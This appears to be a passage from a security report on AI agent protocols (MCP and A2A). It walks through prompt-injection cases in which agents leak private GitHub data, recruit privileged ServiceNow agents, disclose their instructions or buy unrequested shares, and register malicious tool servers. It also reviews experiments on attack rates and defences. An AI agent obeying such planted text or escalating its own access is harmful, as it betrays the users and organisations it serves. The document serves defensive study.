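If one team secures a company's tool servers and another secures its A2A agents, both can do their jobs well and still leave the path between the two systems open. A separate name for the whole path could help the teams look for it together.

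The idea predates May. Zheng and Zhang modelled failures across joined protocols in March. By then AgentAudit, which makes a scanner for MCP systems, was using "context pivoting" for attacks that move from one tool server to another through a shared context. Schneider's *AI agents as attack pivots* had also described agents as a third class of lateral movement, the security industry's term for an intruder's progress from one system to the next.

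Mohiuddin's June draft makes more modest claims than the preprint. It calls protocol pivoting a "lateral-movement pattern", acknowledges earlier work on pivoting within MCP and only outlines the steps across protocols. He tested his scanning tool on servers built to contain the flaws and left validation on production systems to future work.

Other researchers see the underlying flaws as familiar. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* discusses three other MCP cases and doesn't respond to Mohiuddin. It describes request forgery and token passthrough (forwarding a token to a service it wasn't issued for) as "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". Akamai found missing login checks, exposed data and unsafe database queries in three more tool servers, and called them common classes of vulnerability. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) files Google's flaw under the existing category for server-side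 request forgery.

The five fixes don't settle the dispute, because none of the published descriptions includes a step from one agent protocol to another. Each describes a single server that made a request it should have refused. The fixes are good evidence that separate teams make the same mistake in tool servers, as Mohiuddin predicted. They would be stronger evidence of a structural cause if he had also reported how many servers he examined without finding the flaw. Web developers have made this mistake for many years, so it would probably recur in MCP servers even if MCP didn't make it more likely.

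MCP requires tool servers to check their inputs, so he goes too far in his draft when he blames the protocol's lack of binding security requirements. But the input requirement is vague, and a developer could reasonably think that checking the form of an address was enough.

The term "protocol pivoting" therefore better describes an attack route than a new kind of flaw. This affects the repair, because Google could fix its toolbox by changing one component, but no change to the toolbox would make an accounts agent check where a payment request came from.

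### From a public issue to private repositories

The GitHub attack needed only one tool server. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by Invariant Labs in May 2025, describes a test in which a user had a public code repository and several private ones. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers put a hidden instruction in an issue in the user's public repository.

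The user asked an agent to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent ran in Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, and used GitHub's official tool server. It read the planted issue, followed its instruction, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move abroad.

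This was a researcher's demonstration on accounts set up for it. Every request went through the official server with a valid token that covered all the repositories. Invariant Labs stressed that the server's code had no flaw to patch. The boundary failed in the host, which allowed a stranger's text and private repository data into the same context while the agent could still publish.

Claude Desktop asked for confirmation of tool calls by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose to always allow a tool. Invariant Labs mainly recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. A user can partly enforce this limit with GitHub's fine-grained access tokens, which cover only selected repositories. If the token in the test had covered only the public repository, the agent could have followed the same instruction but would have found no private data to publish.

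GitHub has since added an optional lockdown mode to its server. In this mode, the server returns content from public repositories only if the content's author has permission to change the repository's code. This would have hidden the planted issue, but it would also hide most bug reports from outsiders, which are often the reason to have an agent read issues. GitHub's server can now also attach trust labels to public content, which is less restrictive but helps only if the host acts on the labels.

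### ServiceNow agents that recruited other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support requests and internal records. Its Now Assist product lets customers run several agents, which can find one another and share work through ServiceNow's own discovery feature. In *When AI Turns on Its Team* (2025), Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that text from an outsider could reach a more powerful agent through this feature.

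In Costello's demonstration on ServiceNow, a user with few privileges wrote an instruction into a field of a support record, and a user with more privileges later asked an agent to process that record. The agent had a harmless job and lacked the tools to carry out the instruction, so it recruited another agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied sensitive data to a place where the low-privileged user could read it. In a further test, Costello used the same route to give that user an administrator role. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on at the time.

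Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of the person who started the task, not those of whoever wrote the text they read. An administrator only wanted a record sorted, but every agent that joined the task therefore had the administrator's full privileges. Under the narrowing rule, the second agent would have received permission only to sort one record, so it would not have been allowed to assign a new role.

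The chain was possible only if the language model supported discovery, the agents belonged to the same team and each agent was discoverable. According to Costello, all three were default settings. Someone who reviewed the first agent alone would have seen only its modest tools.

ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the settings. AppOmni advised customers to require a person's approval for powerful agents, divide agents into separate teams and watch for unexpected handovers. Separate teams seem the most dependable measure, because an agent cannot recruit another agent it has no way to contact, but customers lose some of the automatic cooperation they bought the product for.

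In a second AppOmni report, in January 2026, Costello described a flaw in how ServiceNow linked outside chat users to accounts. An attacker who knew only a person's email address could act as that person and then use an agent to create an administrator account. This time, ServiceNow treated the flaw as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-12420, and had fixed the systems it hosts by the end of October 2025. The company thus accepted responsibility for the faulty login but left customers responsible for how agents are combined. Responsibility is divided similarly between Anthropic and the developers who use MCP's local transport.

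### Extra questions in an A2A session

In *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2025), Jay Chen and Royce Lu of Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, examined how a malicious remote agent could exploit the back-and-forth messages of an A2A task. They called the method "agent session smuggling".

The researchers built both agents with Google's agent development kit. The client was a financial assistant that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and could trade shares. It delegated requests for market news to a research agent that the researchers controlled, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

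In one test, the research agent answered a request with further questions that seemed relevant to the task. The financial assistant's replies revealed its earlier conversation, its operating instructions and its list of tools. In the other test, the research agent led the assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the final answer, not the exchanges between the agents.

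This case reverses the usual direction of delegation. The client gave the remote agent no permission to trade and none of its own credentials. The remote agent sent a question, which the client's model treated as part of the user's task and answered using its own tools. A check on outgoing permissions would have found nothing wrong.

Chen and Lu described this as abuse of trust between agents and not as a vulnerability in A2A, so there was no protocol patch to wait for. They recommended that clients:

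- ask the user to approve sensitive actions through a channel that the model doesn't control;
- compare each new message with the original task and end the session if it drifts;
- verify the remote agent's identity, for example through a signed Agent Card;
- show the user what the agents are doing.

The approval would have stopped the share purchase but not the leak, since answering a question isn't normally an action that needs approval. A signed card would not have helped much, because the remote agent was malicious from the start and could have signed its own card.

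A2A has since reached version 1.0, and developers still decide when a client must ask its user. The test used one pair of custom-built agents, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it would work against deployed clients.

### Files that add tool servers

Coding agents read text written by other people, and many keep the list of their tool servers in an ordinary file. An agent that can edit this file may add a new server because of something it read. The newsletter aiengsimplified describes such a case in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. Windsurf processed a web page that an attacker controlled, then changed its local MCP configuration to register a malicious tool server. The attacker's commands then ran on the machine without any further action by the user.

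In this case, the agent treated outside text as an instruction, and following it changed which tools the agent had. These two failures usually appear separately. A review of the agent's approved servers the day before would have missed the problem.

Cursor, another code editor, had a related flaw that needed no prompt injection. CloudSEK, a security company, lists it as MCPoison, or CVE-2025-54136. Check Point, which discovered the flaw, explained that Cursor asked the user to approve a project's tool server once and then recognised it by name. A colleague with access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for others to approve it and then replace the command behind the name. Cursor would run the new command whenever someone opened the project.

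Cursor fixed this in version 1.3, released in July 2025, before Check Point published its account. Any change to an entry now requires a new approval. The fix applies the idea of fingerprinting an approved tool to the command that starts the tool. This is sensible, but it depends on the user noticing what has changed. It would also do little against a file that was malicious from the start.

A company's simplest defence is to store the agent's configuration where the agent cannot change it, because an agent that edits code rarely needs to change its own list of tools.

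### Attacks with real victims

The theft of tokens from Salesloft Drift harmed far more organisations than any other case here. Drift is a chat agent that answers visitors on company websites and passes promising ones to sales staff. Its customers connected it to Salesforce, where many kept sales records and support requests, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that attackers used stolen tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read messages in a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

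Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the theft to Salesloft's GitHub account, which the attackers had entered between March and June. The attackers later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens there.

No published account says that prompt injection, MCP or A2A played a part in this incident. The case matters for agents because the stolen tokens, which were stored in one place, gave permission to act for hundreds of principals. Salesforce received valid tokens, and nothing in them showed that someone other than Drift was presenting them. The stolen set included refresh tokens, so short lifetimes for access tokens would not have ended the intrusion.

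Two customers' experiences help show which controls worked and which didn't. Okta, which sells login software, said that attackers had tried to use a token for its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Attackers did steal support cases from Cloudflare, a network company, which found 104 of its own access tokens in the text. It replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. Support staff and customers had pasted those secrets into ordinary messages, which rules about scopes did not cover.

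On 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens. Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace, and Salesloft took the product offline in early September. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, including those for services other than Salesforce. Binding each token to a private key would have made a stolen copy less useful, unless the attackers had also gained access to the key.

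A smaller attack in September 2025 did involve MCP. CloudSEK describes the postmark-mcp package as the first confirmed malicious tool server in actual use. The package let an agent send messages through the email service Postmark, which had not published it. The security company Koi found that fifteen versions had worked as promised. The next version, 1.0.16, secretly sent a copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

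The user had approved the tool and the agent did what the user asked, but the program behind the tool had changed. The developer deleted the package after Koi's discovery, but that didn't remove it from machines that already had it, so users had to uninstall it and change any passwords they had sent by email. Pinning the package to an earlier version would have avoided the change. The number of emails the developer received is unknown.

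### The cases compared

| Case | What crossed | Boundary that failed | Kind of case | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tool servers, 2026 | A web address | Server's check on where requests go | Flaws fixed before known use | Fixes by all five owners |
| GitHub, 2025 | Text from a public issue, then private data | Host's separation of public and private content | Demonstration | Optional lockdown mode and trust labels |
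| ServiceNow, 2025 | Text in a record, with the user's authority | Limit on which agents can join a task | Demonstration | Clearer documentation; behaviour intended |
| A2A session, 2025 | Questions from a remote agent | Client's check that a message belongs to the task | Demonstration | Advice to developers; no protocol patch |
| Cursor, 2025 | A changed command in a shared file | Link between an approval and what the user approved | Flaw fixed before known use | New approval after every change |
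| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Stored OAuth tokens | Protection of tokens at the intermediary | Attack on real victims | Tokens revoked, product taken offline |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | Copies of outgoing email | Control over updates to an approved tool | Attack on real victims | Package deleted |

The two attacks with confirmed victims relied on stolen tokens and a malicious software update, methods older than AI agents. The three demonstrations relied on a language model following instructions in someone else's text. Criminals may also use prompt injection without being detected, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction may leave only a series of normal calls. By contrast, a stolen token leaves records at the service that accepts it, and a malicious package leaves code that researchers can inspect.

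### Why the cases don't give a rate of attack

The rate of attacks on agents can't be calculated, because there is no count of the attacks or of the systems that could have been attacked over the same period. The NSA found that many MCP implementations log little or nothing. Their operators may therefore be unable to detect an attack. Companies that do detect one don't always disclose it. Asana, which makes project-management software, took its tool server offline in June 2025 after finding that one customer might see another's data. SnailSploit's *MCP Security Deep Dive* notes that there was no confirmed breach, and the case became public only because the company told its customers.

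The number of affected systems is just as uncertain. Mohiuddin's five fixes would mean that half of the servers he examined had the flaw if he examined ten, but only 0.5% if he examined a thousand. Even if we knew how many he examined, the result would apply only to the kinds of servers he chose, and researchers tend to choose well-known software and software that looks likely to fail.

Surveys of flaws can estimate how common vulnerabilities are. CloudSEK cites an analysis by BlueRock Security of more than 7,000 MCP servers, of which 36.7%, or roughly 2,600, were vulnerable to server-side request forgery. That figure doesn't measure how many were attacked, and the consequences of an attack would vary widely. A vulnerable server on an isolated test machine may have nothing to expose, while one inside a bank's network might reach hundreds of internal systems.

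CloudSEK reports more than 30 new CVE entries for MCP software in January and February 2026. Such counts rise when developers make more mistakes, but also when more researchers look for flaws or vendors become more willing to publish them. Flaws in hosted services often get no entry because the company can fix them without asking customers to update anything.

Any estimate of how often agents are attacked also depends on what counts as one attack. Salesloft Drift could count as one attack on one company, or as more than 700 attacks on its customers. With so few confirmed attacks on agents, that choice alone would change the estimate several hundredfold. A usable rate would require a defined group of deployments, chosen without regard to known flaws. Their operators would have to record every tool call and delegation over a fixed period and report the months without attacks as well as the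 attacks.

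## Experiments on running agents and tool servers

In an experiment, researchers choose the systems and count every attempt, so they can calculate a success rate, which they can't do from published cases. But the rate applies only to the conditions they chose, and changing one condition can move it from almost 0% to almost 100%.

### What an experiment has to fix

Suppose the manufacturer wants to measure how often a false account number on a supplier's page leads to a wrong payment. It has to settle six things first:

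- The model and its settings, because a newer version may respond differently to the same page.
- The tools, and what each one has permission to do.
- The attacker's access. Someone who can post a customer review has far less of it than someone who runs the supplier's website or the accounts agent.
- The harmless task that the assistant should finish, such as paying this month's bill.
- The success criterion. The assistant might repeat the false number, request a payment to it or complete the payment, and each of these would give a different rate.
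- Whether the attack adapts. Researchers can reuse one fixed text in every run, or let the attacker study each failure and try again, as a real one would.

The attack success rate also depends on how often the assistant encounters the attack. If it makes wrong payments in 12 of 100 runs, the rate is 12%. But if it opened the supplier's page in only 20 of those runs, the attack worked in 60% of the runs where the assistant encountered it. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a comparison of single-agent and multi-agent web systems, reports exposure alongside attack success. It counts a run as inconclusive, not as a successful defence, when the agent never reached the planted text and gave no warning.

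A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent does very little. Here are invented results for three versions of the purchasing assistant, each with 100 bills and a false account number on every supplier's page:

| Version | Paid to the false account | Paid correctly | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra control | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Checks account numbers against company records | 2 | 90 | 8 |
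| Makes no payments after reading a web page | 0 | 15 | 85 |

The ban on payments has the lowest attack success rate, 0%, but a switched-off assistant would also score 0%, because this rate doesn't measure how much work the assistant completes. The ban leaves staff 85 bills to handle, while the check against company records leaves 8 but lets two wrong payments through.

Li and colleagues tested prompt warnings meant to stop agents from copying credentials between MCP servers. The most effective warning reduced unnecessary copying to 0.3% of runs, while the agent still completed 80.5% of its tasks. General reminders to be careful helped little, and the effect varied between models.

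### AgentDojo, then and now

AgentDojo, the 2024 set of simulated tasks on which Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, measures both whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds. Ordinary code checks each outcome by inspecting the final state of the simulated mailbox or bank account and the tool calls that led to it, so neither score depends on a model's judgment.

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) ran attack scenarios from AgentDojo and other older benchmarks through MCP, and reports attack success rates 7 to 15 percentage points higher than without it. This is weak evidence that MCP caused the increase. The paper gives the original figures as ranges or upper limits. For AgentDojo, for example, it compares "below 25%" with 38.7% through MCP. Readers therefore can't separate the protocol's effect from other differences in the set-up.

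AgentDojo's tasks are still in use, but a recent model can make the attacks look harmless.

### Eight rules for tool calls

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, whose current version dates from 6 November 2026, tests whether software can stop a harmful tool call after a model has requested it. The study sets out eight rules:

1. A tool's description never gives anyone permission.
2. A person's approval cannot replace a missing permission.
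3. The check applies to the resource that the tool will actually use, whatever the caller names.
4. A permission belongs to a particular caller, who may be a delegate of the resource's owner.
5. A permission covers stated actions and resources, and it ends when it expires or someone revokes it.
6. When data moves through a managed reference, the software checks both the source and the destination.
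7. Every refusal leaves a record of that particular attempt.
8. Each request carries the protocol information it needs, and an approval works only once.

HCP, the experimental runtime that checks labels on special references, enforces all eight. So does a simpler gateway that the author wrote for comparison, without HCP's code. A script sent 18 harmful requests and 25 legitimate jobs through both of them and through three weaker configurations:

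| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate jobs completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection only, with no permission checks | 18 | 25 |
| Basic controls, with an operator who approves every request | 11 | 24 |
| Basic controls, with an operator who declines every risky request | 3, and 1 unclear | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway | 0 | 25 |

The perfect scores are limited evidence of security, because the attacks were built around the same eight rules that both systems enforce. The comparison between the two operators is more useful. Declining every risky request stopped most of the attacks that had got past the basic controls, but it also stopped ten more legitimate jobs.

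The gateway's equal score suggests that a company could get this protection by adding checks to a gateway it already has, without needing a special runtime.

The author also tested 16 versions of HCP, each with one check removed. Without the check that a permission matches the call, six more attacks succeeded. Several other versions still blocked all 18 attacks, either because another check caught them or because no case tested the removed check. Additional tests exposed failures that the main set had missed, such as an expired approval that still worked.

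### When the model never tries

A language model may not make the harmful request that a script always makes, so the study ran a more realistic test with GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 24 AgentDojo tasks. It attacked the models with prompt injections disguised as part of the user's task and with falsified source documents.

The planted content reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's goal, even without controls. This is encouraging for the model, at least against these attacks, but the sessions did not test the controls because there was no harmful call to block.

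Without controls, the disguised injection achieved its goal in 4 of 17 sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro, including a transfer of money to the attacker. With controls, the model attempted similar actions, but the software blocked every call aimed at the attacker's goal, all seven at the gateway and all three in HCP. The falsified document worked on practice tasks but had no effect on the test tasks.

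The controls blocked ten calls, which shows they can work but isn't enough to estimate how much risk remains. The results changed for only three of the 24 tasks, and the difference in attack success wasn't statistically significant.

A follow-up tested three other models on 24 new tasks. If the first attack text failed, a language model read the transcript and revised the text once. None of the models attempted the attacker's goal in any of the 209 conclusive cases. The study puts the upper limit on the rate of such attempts at 1.8% with 95% confidence, but only for these tasks and an attacker with two tries. Anthropic's auto mode also had a perfect test record before Rehberger reported a successful attack.

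### Permissions that are too exact

The controls in the live tests allowed all read-only tools. They allowed a change only if it matched AgentDojo's reference solution, down to fields such as the recipient or date. These permissions blocked some harmless work. With no attack present, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 19 of 24 tasks without controls, 16 with the gateway and 17 with HCP. In the follow-up, the other three models completed 68 of 69 scored tasks without controls, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP.

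In the first live test, the software blocked 40 calls that were unrelated to an attack. Most differed from the reference solution in the date, title, channel name or city.

The study later examined all 241 changes that the controls had refused across both live tests. Only one was equivalent to the permitted action. Of the rest, 219 had a real difference, 15 used a tool that wasn't in the reference solution, and six could not be classified. Allowing all 241 would have let four attacks succeed.

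These numbers rule out strictness about formatting as the main cause of the refusals, but they don't show that the refused actions were wrong. If an employee asks for a meeting next week, Tuesday and Thursday may both be acceptable, but a permission written for Tuesday blocks Thursday. A company has no reference solution for next month's work, so its permissions would have to be broader than the ones in this test and might let more attacks through.

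### Secrets sent to an allowed address

The study's third experiment used real MCP servers from other developers, including Microsoft's Playwright server for controlling a browser. A script ran prescribed jobs on an isolated network under 132 combinations of task and control, without using a model.

Checking each call separately stopped the script from writing to a file it had no permission to use, but did not prevent a secret from being sent to a permitted destination in an ordinary argument. The manufacturer would have the same problem if the assistant were allowed to message a supplier, because permission to send messages would cover a confidential price list as well as a delivery question.

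The study tested two other methods. A session budget restricts sending once the session has read something sensitive. A managed reference lets the agent move data without seeing it.

| Job | Separate checks on each call | Session budget | Managed references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file without permission | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret to a permitted destination | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
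| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Send a secret that the caller already knew | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Send a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

Managed references did best overall, because they stopped the leak without blocking unrelated work. But they can't withdraw text that an agent has already read, and a tool server has to support them. All three methods failed when the label was missing or wrong.

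The checks add very little computing time. Copying a file took 2.28 milliseconds without controls, and HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol took 4.6 seconds per request, so a user wouldn't notice the difference. HCP's memory use grew by 7.7 MB over 1,000 jobs, compared with 0.7 MB for the gateway, because HCP keeps every task and log entry in memory. For most companies, the tasks that the controls wrongly refuse would be a much bigger problem than the added time and memory.

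### Tool chains in more than 10,000 servers

*Agent Smith in Action* looked for flaws in the public code of 10,121 MCP servers, which the researchers collected between April and July 2025. Their program, SCAN-MCP, finds the code behind each tool and uses a language model to identify where untrusted input could enter and what damage it could do. It then checks, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first could supply something the second uses. It uses fixed rules to discard implausible chains of tools, then drafts a test for each remaining flaw.

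SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools. These are suspected flaws. To see how many were real, the researchers drew a sample of 100 servers, which had 150 reports, and tried to reproduce each one in an isolated machine:

| Kind of report | Reports tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 130 | 105 | 80.8% |
| Chain of tools | 20 | 19 | 95.0% |
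| Total | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |

The remaining 17.3% include reports that the researchers couldn't test, for example because a server needed an outside account, so the true share of false alarms may be lower.

The researchers also ran the last tool of each confirmed chain by itself, with several kinds of input. It did not produce the harmful effect in any of the 19 cases. This is good evidence that the earlier tools were necessary and that reviewing each tool alone would have missed the problem. In one type of chain, a file-writing tool made it possible to bypass a restriction on a command tool. In another, browser tools together disclosed a local file. The developer of a widely used browser server at first considered this disclosure out of scope, but fixed it about two weeks later.

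The 82.7% rate may not hold for all 27,123 reports, because the 20 chain reports in the sample all came from servers with fewer than 50 tools, while larger servers produced 31% of the chain reports overall. Some reports may also describe the same defect, so even if the rate held, the number of distinct flaws could be lower than the 22,400 or so it implies.

SCAN-MCP misses flaws as well. A competing scanner from Tencent had a much higher error rate, with only 70 of its 191 reports confirmed, but 43 of those 70 were single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP had missed. When the researchers turned off SCAN-MCP's filters, it found 44 more real flaws but also produced more than 300 extra reports that they couldn't confirm.

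Each chain in this study lies within a single server. Snyk's demonstration joined two servers, so SCAN-MCP would not have found it. The researchers also called the tools themselves, in the order the attack required, so the results show what a server permits but not how often a model would choose that order.

### A ranking with one protocol untested

A low score can also depend on how much testing the researchers did. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, compared A2A with two other protocols on 14 kinds of weakness. One was CORAL, in which agents communicate through a central server and can pay each other on a blockchain. The other was Agent Communication Protocol. Each protocol received an exposure score:

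E = C + 0.5P

C is the number of confirmed weaknesses and P is the number of partial ones, so a higher score is worse.

| Protocol | Basis of the assessment | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 50 trials on the official server | 7.0 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | 50 trials on a simulation | 9.0 |
| A2A | Published literature only | 12.0 |

In tests of CORAL, the server let a client using an invalid key listen to a session in all 50 trials, and it also accepted invented agent identities. It didn't limit how many sessions a client could open, but it rejected every altered or repeated message and kept sessions separate. Repeated runs are essential when testing a language model, but ordinary server code usually gives the same answer each time, so 50 identical results add little to the first.

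The simulation of Agent Communication Protocol deliberately checked only some signatures, to imitate a careless deployment. Its failures to detect altered messages show what can happen when developers leave an optional protection off. These results don't apply to a careful deployment.

The ranking isn't reliable. A2A's score counts 12 "confirmed" weaknesses, although nobody ran an A2A system for the comparison and the literature predates version 1.0. For CORAL, the detailed results list four confirmed weaknesses and seven theoretical ones that the experiment didn't test. If those seven counted as A2A's do, CORAL would score 11, almost the same as A2A.

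### Content that spreads between agents

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Lee and Tiwari described in 2024, before A2A existed, how an instruction could copy itself from agent to agent, and called this prompt infection. In July 2025, *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) noted that multi-agent systems still lacked quantitative benchmarks. Unit 42's two demonstrations of session smuggling that year showed that a remote agent could mislead its client, but did not show how often this would happen.

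Researchers have since run many more tests. *SoK* (2026), a review from September, identifies 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 42 test an attack or failure, but only 16 of the 42 also test a defence.

Some newer experiments follow content over several steps. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a random codeword unrelated to the task and counts an agent as reached when the word appears in its output. This measures spread without planting anything harmful. But an agent might repeat a meaningless word and still refuse a dangerous instruction, so the rate at which agents repeat the codeword isn't an attack success rate.

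*Mind Viruses* (2026) uses a stricter test. Its agents lose their context after every session and keep only their files. An agent counts as infected if those files contain both the planted idea and instructions likely to make the agent spread it later. In one example, the infection rate at the third hop is about 16%. The agents communicate in pairs through a simple message tool, not A2A.

In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), planted goals spread through work that agents shared. Agents infected early passed the goal to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, enough for the infection to grow until few uninfected agents remained. But 53% of infected agents infected nobody, and the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three agents that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run, so a company could start by checking the output of its most widely read agents.

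Agents also passed on the goal more reliably than the instruction to spread it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the infection rate was 0.98 for the goal alone and 0.71 for the goal with its spreading instruction, because agents often reworded the instruction. A filter that searched for the original wording could miss the reworded versions.

### From an altered message to a wrong payment

An attack that gets past one agent may still fail at the next. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured the two stages separately. They ran teams of agents over A2A, Agent Network Protocol and Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which routes messages through a central coordinator. BCS comes from Ant Group, where several of the researchers work.

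The tests covered 975 pairs of tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. Each pair had a harmless version and one in which a legitimate participant changed something under its control, such as its own description or a result it returned. This attacker had no stolen credentials and couldn't alter other agents. Three models each ran both versions of every pair, for a total of 5,850 runs.

In one finance task, a coordinator needs to know whether a batch of payments has been approved. The attacker changes the description of its own service so that the coordinator will choose it to check the approval. The first stage of the attack succeeds if the coordinator chooses that service, and the second succeeds only if the agent handling the payments accepts the false answer and prepares a payment it should have held.

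| Altered item, protocol and model | First stage succeeded | Led to harm after a first-stage success |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a result, Agent Network Protocol, GLM-5.2 | 97.3% | 7.1% |
| Routing of a message, BCS, GPT-5.6 Terra | 48.3% | 100.0% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the approximate share of all completed pairs that ended in harm. That share is about 7% for the altered content (0.973 × 0.071) and 48% for the altered routing (0.483 × 1). A benchmark that stopped after the first stage would wrongly rank the altered content as the greater risk.

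A2A did poorly at both stages. Averaged over the five attack types, the first stage of the attack succeeded in 97.6% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the model, and 82.8% to 85.5% of those successes led to harm. Later agents sometimes stopped an attack by asking for evidence or writing their own scripts to check a claim.

Liu and colleagues also asked a model to identify the responsible agent from the logs. The model's average F1 score was 20% with A2A's own records and 100% when the records also linked the choice of agent, the delivery of the message, its use and the final effect. This supports linking the records, although the comparison used only attacks that the researchers had designed and could trace.

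They then added a guard that checked whether a message had authority for its intended use and passed any restrictions on to later agents. In 195 finance pairs with MiniMax-M3, average first-stage success fell from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of those successes that led to harm fell from 65.5% to 31.2%. Completion fell from about 99.8% to 95.1%. Completion means only that both versions of a task finished with a result the researchers could evaluate, whether or not it was correct, so the guard may have hurt task performance more than this drop shows.

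The published number of runs also doesn't explain one of the A2A percentages. The guard experiment had 65 A2A pairs, so a single incomplete pair would reduce overall completion to 98.5%. Yet the results give 99.9% completion for one type of attack, which has even fewer pairs. The large differences between types of attack are probably sound, but small differences between A2A results deserve little weight. The model that ran the agents also judged the less clear-cut outcomes, so it could have repeated its own mistakes.

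### Tests that join MCP and A2A

Most benchmarks cover one protocol at a time. A2ASecBench tests attacks on A2A's own messages and tasks, for example, while several others test MCP servers. Anbiaee and colleagues compared four protocols but ran experiments only on MCP, because their test, in which a client calls the wrong tool provider, doesn't transfer directly to protocols between agents. The evidence about failures that cross from one connection to another is therefore uneven:

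| Claim | Study | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| Agents carry credentials between MCP servers without an attacker | Li and colleagues | Live models and working tool servers |
| A label on an MCP record affects what the host sends over A2A | Mahapatra | Live models, with a simulated tool server and remote agent |
| Failures cross between chained MCP servers, and between MCP and Agent Client Protocol | Zheng and colleagues | Software kits, without a live model |
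| Text from MCP leads to a wider permission over A2A | Zheng and colleagues | A formal model only |

Mahapatra's setup is the closest to the purchasing assistant's situation, but both connections were local stand-ins, and the model made only one decision in each trial, whether to send a message or stop.

Claude Sonnet 5 avoided leaks only by sending nothing, because every message it sent contained at least one value from the customer's record. GPT-5.6 Terra sent messages in 66 of its 120 trials and never copied a value. This difference matters to a company that needs its agents to communicate, but a count of leaks alone would not have shown it. The scoring counted only exact copies, however, so it would have missed a paraphrased secret.

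An earlier experiment in the same project tested the opposite direction. A remote agent sent a message over A2A that falsely claimed a change already had approval, and the host's model could then call a tool or stop. About half of the 319 usable trials used an honest message for comparison. None of the four models requested a tool that would change anything, but the false claim did make Claude Sonnet 5 less likely to stop. It stopped in 95% of trials after the honest message and in only 25% after the false one, when it often ran a read-only check instead.

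Mahapatra doesn't treat the absence of harmful requests as proof that the models resisted. The task may have given them too little reason to change anything, whatever the message claimed. A better test would include a positive control, in which a genuine approval reliably leads the model to make the change. If the model then refused only when the approval was false, that would be evidence of resistance.
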